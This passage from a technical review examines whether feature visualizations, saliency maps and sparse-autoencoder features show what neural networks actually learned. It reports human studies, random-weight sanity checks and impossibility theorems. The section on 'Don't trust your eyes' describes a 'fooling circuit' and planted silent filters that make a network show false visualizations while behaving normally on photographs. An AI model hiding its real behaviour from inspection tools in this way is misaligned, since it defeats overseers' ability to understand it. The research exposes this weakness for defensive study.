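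The ten participants in the first experiment were right in 82 ± 4 percent of trials with optimized images and 92 ± 2 percent with photographs (margins are two standard errors). They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, they scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72 percent correct for optimized images and 91 percent for photographs. People with experience of such networks did no better than lay people, and it made little difference whether the channels were random or hand-picked for their clear visualizations.

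The 82 percent result implies that the optimized images contain something specific to the channel. The 2017 method applies the same prior to every channel, so images that showed only the prior would not have helped people tell what a particular channel responds to.

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how units behave on natural images, and that supporters of optimized images count their independence from natural images as a strength. This is a good answer if the question is which images better help people predict a unit's response to photographs. It does not settle which images better show the mechanism, because participants can do just as well in this task by using features that only correlate with the unit's response. Suppose the lawn-mower unit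 ignores grass. Participants who see nine photographs of mowers on lawns can pick the new photograph with grass in it and will usually be right, even though the grass has no effect on the unit. An optimized image without grass would be more faithful to the unit but would give participants one less clue.

### Larger networks and harder choices

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same task to compare nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, and collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units. With dataset examples, people scored about 80 percent on every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, even though larger networks have more units and less need to make one unit respond to several things. Training on 400 million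 images instead of about one million made no practical difference either.

Dataset examples helped people more than optimized images did on every network for which the researchers tested both. They made no optimized images for the vision transformers, because they could not justify a step in the available method. Optimized images helped significantly more with a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than with an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the view that adversarial patterns are one reason these images are hard to interpret. Dataset examples still helped far more than optimized images with the adversarially trained network.

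In a further experiment on two networks, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which still activate it strongly. People's accuracy dropped sharply when they were shown dataset examples and fell close to chance when they were shown optimized images. So what people learn from an optimized image seems to apply mainly to the few photographs that activate the unit most.

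Some of the correct answers in this task also come from elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the activation range, which reveal little about the unit. Participants still scored 60.0 percent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent on the vision transformer ViT-B/32, above the expected 50 percent, because they could see what the unit does not respond to and rule out the test photograph that resembled it. With the original references, ResNet-50 scored higher than the transformer, 83 percent to 80, but the transformer ranks higher once these baseline scores are subtracted.

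Elimination may explain part of the advantage of photographs, because it is easier to match a photograph to another photograph than to an optimized image. It cannot explain all of it, because photographs still helped more when Borowski and colleagues made elimination impossible by showing a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. Participants were correct 73 percent of the time with photographs and 64 percent with optimized images.

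### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

To separate causes from correlates, a test has to change one and leave the other alone. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes such a test, again on GoogLeNet. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of it with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square. They tried every position and kept the two versions with the lowest and highest activation. Participants saw both and had to say which activates the unit more. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to lawn mowers and ignores grass will choose the version in which the mower is still visible.

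Each of five groups of 50 crowdworkers saw a different kind of reference image. The two first authors also did all the trials to estimate how well a person who fully understands the task can do.

| Reference images | Crowdworkers, percent correct | First authors, percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nine optimized images | 67 ± 4 | 69 ± 5 |
| Nine dataset examples | 67 ± 3 | 73 ± 3 |
| Five dataset examples and four optimized images | 67 ± 3 | 68 ± 4 |
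| Dataset examples, blurred except for the most important patch | 66 ± 3 | 70 ± 4 |
| None | 60 ± 3 | 62 ± 3 |

(The paper's abstract gives 68 ± 4 percent for optimized images.) Every kind of reference image helped a little, and optimized images helped no more than the others. With these margins, the difference between optimized images and dataset examples is zero, give or take about 5 points. A large advantage for optimized images is therefore unlikely, at least in this task, but a small one is possible.

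People could have achieved most of their accuracy without reference images. Always choosing the version in which the main object is least covered gives 63 percent accuracy, as does always choosing the one whose square hides the less varied part of the picture. The square is also imprecise because its size and shape are fixed. It may cover both the mower's wheel and the grass around it, in which case a participant who knows that only one of them matters cannot use that knowledge.

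The blurred photographs show which patch matters most in each reference photograph, which is close to what participants needed to know, yet participants who saw them scored only 66 percent. No kind of image raised crowdworkers above 67 percent. It is therefore unclear whether any image could have done much better, so equal scores are weak evidence that the images are equally informative.

### Images made by newer methods

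The studies described so far used the 2017 method, and better images might help people predict more accurately. Fel and colleagues repeated the occlusion test with MACO, which fixes the amounts of coarse and fine detail in the image. They analysed answers from 174 people, who saw MACO images, images from the 2017 method or no reference images. The units were three networks' class outputs for 19 classes, such as peacock, broccoli and cowboy boot.

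MACO images helped, but the 2017 images did not help significantly. The paper reports effects as differences in log-odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. MACO images raised the log-odds by 0.92 over no images, or by 0.69 with a mask that fades out the less important areas. Someone who would be right 60 percent of the time without images would be right about 79 percent of the time with MACO images, or 75 percent with the masked ones. The 2017 images raised the log-odds by 0.26, which would bring the same person to about 66 percent. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues had found almost exactly the same gain with this older method.

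However, the units in this study correspond to named classes. A person who recognizes a peacock in the reference images will choose the version in which the peacock is visible, and the word "peacock" would probably have worked as well. The study shows that MACO images are easier to recognize, but participants saw no dataset examples or class names, so it cannot show that adding the images would help people more than either would alone.

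The result also depends heavily on where the squares go. In a pilot study that used the placement rule from 2021, people who saw no reference images were right 83 percent of the time, because one square often covered only background. Fel and colleagues then moved that square to another object or to another part of the same object.

Görgün and colleagues tested their own method, VITAL, on 42 people with a protocol based on these studies. For nine inner units of ResNet50, participants were right 95.24 percent of the time with VITAL, 88.89 percent with MACO and 87.30 percent with the 2017 method. These percentages correspond to 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126, so VITAL led MACO by eight answers. VITAL copies statistics from the unit's dataset examples, so its images partly show people those examples, and the study did not test how well people do with the examples alone.

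More recent studies have replaced the choice between two images with other tasks. Colin and colleagues asked people to click on the part of a new image where a feature is active, and to describe the feature in words. Participants could not answer by eliminating a wrong image. They saw a MACO image together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature is active in them, so their scores do not isolate the effect of the MACO image. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), people saw five dataset examples with the activation written on each patch, then estimated 16 such values for each of ten new images. That study covered only two features and used no optimized images, but the same task could test whether an optimized image improves people's estimates across the whole range of activations.

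### Three explanations for equal scores

The occlusion test does not establish whether optimized images contain useful information that dataset examples lack. Showing both kinds of image in the mixed condition did not help, which is what we would expect if the optimized images added nothing, as with the linear unit under a prior that matches the data. But the mixed condition replaced four dataset examples with four optimized images, so any gain from the optimized images may have cancelled a loss from showing fewer dataset examples.

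People may also do well in these tests without understanding the unit, by knowing what photographs usually contain. In the first test by Borowski and colleagues, people without reference images scored near chance, so this knowledge was not enough by itself, though it could still help people match one photograph to another. In the occlusion test, it explains more than half of the above-chance success, because people without references scored 10 points above chance and the references added only 7. Crowdworkers' choices also agreed more with a program that predicts where people look in a picture than with each other.

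Alternatively, the optimized images may contain the right information in a form that people read badly. The occlusion data support this explanation too. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues measured agreement between participants with Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). It was 0.33 among people who saw dataset examples, 0.14 among those who saw optimized images, and 0.28 among those who saw neither. The optimized images thus seem to have led people to different conclusions about the same unit. The MACO result also supports this explanation, since changing how the images were made improved predictions about the same units. Experience with neural networks does not seem to help, since experts in the study by Borowski and colleagues scored no higher than lay people.

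The experiments cannot decide between these explanations, because nobody knew exactly what the units respond to. A test would need units known to respond to one thing but not to what usually appears with it, such as a unit that responds to mowers but not to grass. If people saw an optimized image without grass and still based their choices on grass, they would be misreading the image. If the image did contain grass, the image itself would be misleading them.

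### Optimized images as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of optimized images can reply that the images are meant to help researchers form hypotheses about a unit, which they then test in other ways, and were never meant for predicting activations. Borowski and colleagues describe a related "natural science" approach, promoted by Olah and others, in which researchers study one network at length and make empirical claims that stand until someone falsifies them. Fel and colleagues likewise recommend optimized images as a complement to other methods and as a guard against confirmation bias.

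This reply is fair, and the human studies do not refute it. Participants had seconds to choose between two answers and could not run their own experiments. The scores are also averages over many units. A researcher benefits if an image reveals something unexpected about a single unit, as with the diagonal strokes of feature 9984 in Stable Diffusion. In the occlusion test, though, the different kinds of reference image also gave similar scores for most individual units, so such cases were not common there.

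But anyone who makes this reply also gives up the claim that an optimized image alone shows what causes a unit's response. The evidence then comes from the later test, and someone has to decide which hypotheses to test. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out that a person usually has to inspect the images to judge whether they are reasonable. People's confidence is a poor guide here. Colin and colleagues compared six networks, and participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a predecessor of DINOv3, but located those features least accurately.

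## Explanations tested on networks with random weights

An explanation can look convincing and still have nothing to do with what the network learned. Researchers can detect some of these cases by replacing the network's weights, which hold everything it has learned, with random numbers and then producing the explanation again. If the explanation stays the same, it doesn't depend on anything the network learned.

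Researchers devised this test for saliency maps, which show how much each pixel of a given photograph matters to the network's output. The simplest saliency map displays the gradient ∂f/∂x for an unaltered image. In input optimization, gradient ascent uses the same derivatives to change the image repeatedly.

### Which saliency maps change with the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomized weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they randomized one layer after another, starting at the output, until no learned weights remained. In the other, they randomized a single layer and kept the rest. They tested Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared saliency maps from before and after randomization by the rank correlation of pixel values, with and without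 their signs, by the correlation of edge directions, and by SSIM, an index that compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches.

The gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, which shows where the last convolutional layer's activations favour the class. Guided backpropagation failed, as did a method that combines it with GradCAM. Many networks apply a ReLU to each unit, which replaces negative values with zero. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but also sets negative gradient values to zero at each ReLU on the way back from the output to the pixels. Its maps are much cleaner than the plain gradient's, but they hardly changed even when every weight was random.

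Two further methods passed or failed depending on the measure. One multiplies the gradient by the image, pixel by pixel. The other, integrated gradients, first averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the photograph. With both, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of layers, because the photograph is a factor in the product and shows through almost any gradient. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the signs of the values were ignored, but when they were kept it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. In *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly had made a similar point about an earlier paper by Adebayo's group. The values of integrated gradients add up to the difference in the network's score between the photograph and the blank image, and this sum shrinks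 toward zero as the weights become random. Rescaling the map for display hides this change, so the picture can fail the test even when the values behind it pass.

In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they matched more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels, which is possible only by memorizing the examples. On new images, such a network can only guess. Its gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels. The guided backpropagation maps differed too, but they still marked most of a digit's strokes as important, so a viewer could easily have taken them for a sensible explanation. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces very similar pictures.

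### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain how guided backpropagation behaves in a small network with random weights. The network has one layer of convolutional filters, a ReLU, and a layer of output weights for each class. A filter w passes on a signal from an image patch y only if w·y is positive. For each patch, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that passed on a signal, each multiplied by its output weight if that weight is positive and by zero otherwise.

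Random filters point in all directions equally often. Those with w·y > 0 are the half that lean toward y, and when one adds them up, their sideways parts cancel. If the filter weights are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation c, the average contribution is

E[w · 1(w·y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖,

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. This is a multiple of the patch itself, so the map redraws the photograph. The class enters only through the output weights, and the average of their positive parts is the same for every class. In the ordinary gradient the output weights keep their signs, the contributions cancel, and noise remains.

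The cancellation requires many filters relative to the size of a patch. For patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, around a thousand filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In a network without convolutions, the whole image is one patch. Guided backpropagation produced noise for such a network with 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller image, it produced a worse picture than it did for a convolutional network with 64 filters.

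Training changes the guided backpropagation map less than one might expect. The filters of a trained network no longer point in all directions, so patches that excite few of them, such as those without edges, disappear from the map. Nie and colleagues found that the map from a random VGG-16, a 16-layer classifier, reproduced every fine detail of a photograph of a cat, while the map from the trained VGG-16 left out much of the background. The map therefore depends on the learned weights of the convolutional layers, but hardly on the class. Nie and colleagues also made an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda that caused the network to classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

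### What an untrained network already favours

The architecture alone can thus produce a recognizable picture when the input includes the photograph. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, showed that it also favours natural-looking pictures over noise. They gave an image generator random weights and a fixed block of noise as its input, then adjusted the weights until the output matched a single target image. The generator has two million weights and can eventually reproduce almost any picture, but it reproduced a photograph much faster than it reproduced white noise or the same photograph with its pixels scrambled.

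If the target is a noisy photograph, stopping early therefore gives a cleaner one. On nine standard test images, this method reached a quality of 31.00 decibels after averaging over steps and over two runs, compared with 31.42 for an established hand-designed method. It used no other photographs. Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, found that the generator fits coarse detail before fine detail, so early stopping works like a blur. In effect, stopping early imposes this preference for coarse detail as a prior. The preference lies mostly in the path of the search, since a generator that trains for long enough also reproduces the flaws.

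Ulyanov and colleagues also used the untrained generator as the prior when searching for images that produce the same activations as a given photograph in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The results looked about as natural as those from a generator trained for this purpose. Optimized images can therefore look natural without a prior learned from photographs. The architecture of the classifier under study can also make them look less natural, for example when strided convolutions produce checkerboard patterns.

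Those experiments still used a trained classifier. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) gave random weights to VGG-19, a somewhat deeper relative of VGG-16. Starting from white noise, they searched for an image whose activations match those of a photograph, and the random network gave better reconstructions than the trained one. Reconstructions from the trained network's last pooling layer rarely showed even the contours. This makes sense, since a classifier learns to discard details that do not matter for the class. Matching the correlations between the random network's channels instead produced textures almost indistinguishable from the originals.

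The random weights had been selected layer by layer, keeping the draws that best reconstructed a picture of a monkey, but random weights without this selection also gave closer reconstructions than the trained network. All these searches matched the activations of a photograph, so a lifelike result is no evidence that the network has learned anything about the object. VITAL matches the activations of reference photographs in a similar way, so its images might look lifelike on an untrained network too.

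### Objections to the test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of images can decide the test's outcome. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so trained and random networks both respond to it. Even a method that works perfectly will then highlight the digit for both networks, and the two maps will agree.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one, here the espresso, determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both halves for a random network, so it passed this test. The evidence consists of example maps, but it fits the analysis of Nie and colleagues, since training on such a task can teach the convolutional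 layers to filter out the baboon. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they doubt that this requirement is strict enough to separate good methods from bad ones.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking explanation methods by similarity score. Two maps of unrelated noise have zero covariance and therefore an SSIM close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, and part of their good score comes from that noise. When they blurred the regions that each map ranked highest, the class probability fell faster with guided backpropagation than with the gradient, although the randomization test ranks the gradient higher.

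They also show that randomizing from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. In a ResNet-34, where skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged, the class scores before and after randomizing one late layer remained strongly correlated, so a faithful map should also remain similar. Even without skip connections, strong activations from the lower layers tend to dominate the random layers that follow, so a photograph's conspicuous regions stay conspicuous in the map. For example, suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed into a unit with random weights. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes more is at most about 3 percent.

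Binder and colleagues still accept the test as a yes-or-no check for whether randomization has any effect. This use is sensible, but even then the answer depends on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after full randomization, although the rank correlation of its patches had turned negative. The overlap between its most important tenth of patches and the original tenth was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The maps were smooth and had no negative values, and any two such maps have a high cosine similarity.

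A newer version of the test avoids similarity altogether. As *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) defines it, the score is

(complexity on the random network − complexity on the trained network) / complexity on the trained network,

with complexity measured by the entropy of the map's histogram. A method that always returned the same kind of noise would score about zero here, while SSIM would reward it.

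### Interpretable features in random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same control to language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For each of 100 features per autoencoder, another language model wrote a description based on text that activates the feature. It then used the description to try to identify which marked tokens activate the feature.

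The scores for trained and random weights overlapped on the largest model and were further apart on the smallest models. A control that replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise scored close to chance, so the scoring method did not cause the overlap.

The likely reason is that text already has the structure an autoencoder is trained to find. Suppose a token's embedding is a sum of a few features from a large set, written Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A layer of random weights W turns it into WDz, which is still a combination of the same few features. Heap and colleagues support this with toy models, though they also find signs that random networks add such structure themselves.

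They could tell the models apart with a different measure, the entropy of a feature's activation over tokens, which is low if the feature responds to one or a few tokens. Entropy rose with depth in the trained model, as expected if later layers combine words into more abstract features, but stayed low in the random models. A feature that responds to only one word is easy to describe and has coherent dataset examples, even in a network that has learned nothing. Dataset examples therefore need this control as much as optimized inputs do.

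*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. In one baseline, the directions that represent the features stayed at their random starting values. In another, training could change the directions, but their cosine similarity to the starting values had to stay at or above 0.8. On the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, such baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), in detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and in targeted edits of the model (0.73 against 0.72).

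The looser baseline is only partly random, because a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its start. But Korznikov and colleagues also report a result that doesn't depend on the baselines. They tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features of varying frequency, and three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features while explaining 71 percent of the variance.

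### The same controls for optimized inputs

The equivalent test for an optimized input is to repeat the whole search on a different network, keeping the prior and settings the same. Three networks are useful for comparison.

| Network for comparison | What differs | What a similar result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, random weights | Everything learned | The architecture, the imposed prior or the search produced it |
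| Same architecture, trained on shuffled labels | The relation between images and labels | It does not depend on what the labels taught the network |
| Same architecture and data, new starting weights | Accidents of one training run | It is not peculiar to one network |

The unit with two inputs shows how the comparison with random weights works. Under the prior with correlation 0.9, the learned weights (1, 0) gave the optimum (1, 0.9). If the random weights are (0, 1), which have nothing in common with the learned ones, the optimum is (0.9, 1), and the two optima have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Under a prior that treats the inputs as unrelated, the similarity would be 0, so the control correctly shows that the similarity comes from the correlated prior.

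Comparison with a random unit can also miss the prior's influence. Suppose there is a third input, uncorrelated with the other two, and the random unit depends only on that one. Its optimum is (0, 0, 1), which looks nothing like the learned unit's (1, 0.9, 0), yet the 0.9 still comes from the prior. Similarly, a generator that puts grass under every lawn mower may put none in the pictures of a random unit, because those pictures contain no mower. Covering the grass is still necessary to find out whether it matters to the learned unit. Another check is needed to determine whether an optimized image activates the unit along the same path through the network as a photograph does.

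The random weights also need a suitable scale. If they make the gradient of f ten times weaker, the same λ gives the prior ten times as much influence, and the picture may look natural for that reason alone. Heap and colleagues drew most of their random weights to match the mean and variance of the trained ones. The resulting models resembled the trained model more than a model with Pythia's actual starting weights did.

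Shuffled labels are most useful for class outputs. A "ladybug" output trained on shuffled labels has memorized an arbitrary collection of photographs. If its optimized image still showed a red shell with black spots, the labels could not be the reason. For the linear unit fitted by least squares, shuffling brings the covariances with the label close to zero, so the optimum under the data-matched prior, Cov(x, y)/λ, nearly vanishes. The original image passes the test because it depends on training, but it shows the pattern rather than the filter, so it can still be wrong about which inputs the unit uses.

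When two trained networks are compared, their class outputs correspond directly, but their hidden units have no fixed order, so a researcher must first match them. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) matched neurons in pairs of networks and displayed the nine images that activate each neuron most. Even two untrained networks showed some similarity, so a match between trained networks is hard to interpret without that baseline. Researchers also need to run several searches on each network to measure how much the results vary with the search's starting point alone.

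A limited literature search found no study that applies the random-weights control to feature visualization by maximizing single units in trained and untrained networks and comparing the images. He and colleagues come closest, but they searched for inputs that match a photograph's activations rather than maximize single units. Szokalski and Modrzejewski's same-seed comparison is a related but less demanding test.

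The control would take little preparation for token searches, because Pythia's untrained weights are public. Heap and colleagues have already used them. Schwarzschild and colleagues changed the target text in their sanity checks. Running the search for famous quotations on the untrained Pythia-1.4B would change the network instead, and any short prompt found there could not be due to memorization.

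## Networks altered to fake their visualizations, and a check on unaltered ones

Randomizing a network's weights tests whether an optimized image depends on what the network learned, but not whether the network processes that image the way it processes photographs. Training places few limits on what a network does with inputs very unlike photographs, so a unit could in principle respond to feathers in photographs and still have a donut as its optimized image. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) deliberately built such networks, then checked whether an unaltered network also processes optimized images differently from photographs.

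### A circuit that tells photographs from optimized images

Their first method adds a few units to a trained GoogLeNet, which the paper calls by its other name, Inception-V1. The resulting "fooling circuit" has six units, labelled A to F. F is an existing output unit that responds to feathers, and D is an existing output unit that responds to donuts. E is a new classifier that looks at the network's input and outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a feature visualization, finished or unfinished. B and C act as gates, and A adds their outputs:

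B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

The constant k is at least as large as D and F ever get, say 100. Suppose a photograph of a feather gives F = 12, D = 1 and E = 1. Then B = max(0, 1 − 100) = 0 and C = 12, so A = F = 12. During a feature visualization E is 0, so C = max(0, F − 100) = 0, and A equals D and has the same gradient. Gradient ascent on A therefore draws a donut, although A ignores donuts in photographs.

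The fooling circuit depends on E, a small convolutional network. Geirhos and colleagues trained E on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and 472,500 images from visualization runs, taken at 15 stages of each run. It classified 99.49 percent of new images correctly, including visualizations of units it had not seen in training. Adding a fooling circuit to every unit of GoogLeNet's last layer lowered the network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet (the share of images for which its top-ranked label is correct) only from 69.146 to 68.744 percent. The loss comes from photographs that E misclassifies as visualizations.

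The circuit can give each class the visualization of another class, or show any picture. To show a picture such as the Mona Lisa, a single filter as large as the input replaces D, with the picture's pixel values as its weights. Unusual photographs rarely expose the change. On NINCO, a collection of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes, the altered network gave the same prediction as the original for 98.62 percent of images. The circuit also worked when the random transformations in the search were switched off, because E recognized the resulting images just as reliably.

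### Units that stay silent on photographs

The second method needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that optimized images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. In a hidden layer of ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues added an extra term to each unit's output y:

ȳ = y + max(0, (αw + βu)·x + b)

Here x is the input to the layer, w is the unit's original filter, and u is a filter at right angles to w that determines what the visualization will show. The numbers α and β set how much of each filter goes into the combined filter, and b is negative. If the combined filter never gives more than 10 on a photograph and b is −10, the extra term is zero for every photograph. A search that increases y also tends to increase the combined filter's output, because w is part of it. Once that output passes 10, the extra term becomes positive and steers the search toward the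 planted image.

All 512 units of the layer ended up with nearly identical visualizations, and the network's ImageNet accuracy did not change. Starting the search from a photograph instead of noise made no difference. The method also worked on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, whose units respond to optimized images and photographs with more similar strength. For this network, the researchers had to let the extra term respond to the top 1 percent of natural activations, which lowered accuracy from 63.924 to 63.784 percent.

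Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a search might avoid the silent units if it stopped at an activation level typical of photographs, but they expect that someone who knew the stopping rule could adapt the network to it. Their two methods show that a unit's visualization can be unrelated to its behaviour on photographs, but not that this happens in ordinary networks, which have no hidden classifier or planted filters.

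### Comparing activations in an unaltered network

Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested the original GoogLeNet. If the visualization of the "cat" output shows what the network recognizes in cats, it should activate roughly the same hidden units as photographs of cats. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations for each class output with the 2017 method, and compared them with photographs that the network classified correctly.

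For each layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations that two images cause. It is 1 if both images put all the layer's activations in the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They then rescaled the average correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, r_vis, as

s = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff),

where r_same is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class and r_diff is the average for photographs of different classes. If r_same were 0.3, r_diff 0.1 and r_vis 0.12, for example, s would be 0.1. A score of 1 means that a cat visualization resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble each other. A score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

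The similarity measure s stayed close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Some rise is expected there because the last layers determine the class score that the search maximizes. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern. Researchers have reported a similar difference between optimized prompts and ordinary text inside language models.

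Visualizations may score low because any unusual image would. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues took the two baselines from other sets of photographs, including NINCO. Same-class photographs in those sets still resembled each other much more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. But this test compares unusual photographs with one another, and they may all be unusual in the same way. Comparing drawings or heavily blurred photographs of cats with ordinary cat photographs would be more like comparing visualizations with ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that visualizations may be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

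The measure also depends on where features appear in the image, because it compares activations (802,816 in the largest layer) position by position. A visualization often repeats a feature all over the image, whereas photographs tend to show one object near the centre. The same channels could respond to both but in different places, and the correlation would be low. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much of the gap comes from these differences in position.

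### Whether a different path makes the image useless

Geirhos and colleagues conclude from this result that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. But they tested only the output units of one network, with one visualization method, and they note that other networks may give different results.

A visualization can also differ from photographs for a good reason. Two photographs of airplanes often share a blue sky, which makes their activations more similar whether or not the sky affects the "airplane" output. Olah and colleagues wanted optimized images to leave out things that merely appear alongside what a unit detects. A visualization that succeeded would score lower on this check because the sky was missing. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a misleading image can also pass. If a unit responds only to grass and its visualization shows realistic cows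 on grass, the image will resemble photographs of cows at every layer and still misrepresent what the unit responds to.

The check measures which hidden units are active, but many of them may not affect the output in question. A more direct test would be to switch off the hidden units that matter most for cat photographs and measure whether the cat visualization also stops activating the cat output. If it did, the photographs and the visualization would depend on the same important units, even if their overall correlation was low.

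Optimized images helped people predict activations in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, so they have some use. But those experiments used hidden channels, and the path check covered class outputs. Nobody has shown that the same images both fail the check and help people predict activations.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) shows that the failure depends on the method. Its search starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximizes

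f(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖,

averaged over random crops τ, where h gives the activations of an early layer. The second term keeps the early activations close to those of the photograph. With a moderate λ, the resulting images correlated with photographs of the class even more than those photographs did with one another. Without the penalty, they drifted back toward ordinary visualizations.

This success is partly due to the method's design, since the search starts from a photograph and the penalty favors similar hidden activations. VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, matches activations to those of real images even more directly, so it would probably do well too. A picture can also score highly without explaining the photograph it came from. When the photograph-based method amplified the "school bus" output for a photograph of an iguana, it added school-bus features that the network had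 not detected in the original. The method's paper adds a separate map of important regions to prevent this misreading.

The paper also tested whether the new images help people predict which of two photographs activates a unit strongly. The photographs were unlike the unit's top dataset examples. Participants were right 58.4 percent of the time with the new images, 55.9 percent with dataset examples and 50.3 percent with neither. The paper reports a significant advantage, but each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gain over dataset examples is small and uncertain.

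### What the extremes of a function reveal

Even a perfect search finds only the inputs at which a unit's activation is highest or lowest. Geirhos and colleagues proved how little this guarantees about all other inputs. Let f be a function that assigns every input x in [0, 1]^d, such as an image with d pixel values, an activation between 0 and 1. An ideal feature visualization provides

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max),

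the inputs with the lowest and highest activations and those two activations. Let D be any rule that turns this information into a prediction of the whole function. The theorem states that for every such rule and every f, there is another function f′ of the same kind with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

max over x of |f′(x) − D(Φ(f′))(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2.

If we know only the minimum and maximum values of a function, f_min and f_max, we can guess their midpoint and never be off by more than half the difference between them. Also knowing where the extremes lie gives no better guarantee. This result holds for functions in general, for neural networks, and even for functions that are piecewise affine (made of flat pieces) or monotonic (only rising or only falling).

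Two functions of a single input show why:

f₁(x) = 0.2x + 1.6 max(0, x − 0.5)

f₂(x) = 1.8x − 1.6 max(0, x − 0.5)

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |

Both functions rise from 0 to 1 in two straight pieces. If x is the fraction of an image that a feather pattern covers, the first unit hardly responds until the pattern covers more than half the image, while the second responds strongly at half. Both units have the same optimized image, so it cannot show which unit it came from. Any single guess of the unit's response at x = 0.5 is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them. Making the bend sharper raises this error to the theorem's 0.5.

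A second theorem concerns the easier question of whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. At x = 0.5, f₁ is closer to the minimum and f₂ is closer to the maximum, so knowing the extremes isn't enough to answer this either. Stronger assumptions about f help only a little. For convex functions, the guaranteed error falls to a quarter of the range, and a known limit on how fast f can change helps only if the limit is low. Only constant functions and straight lines with one input can always be recovered exactly.

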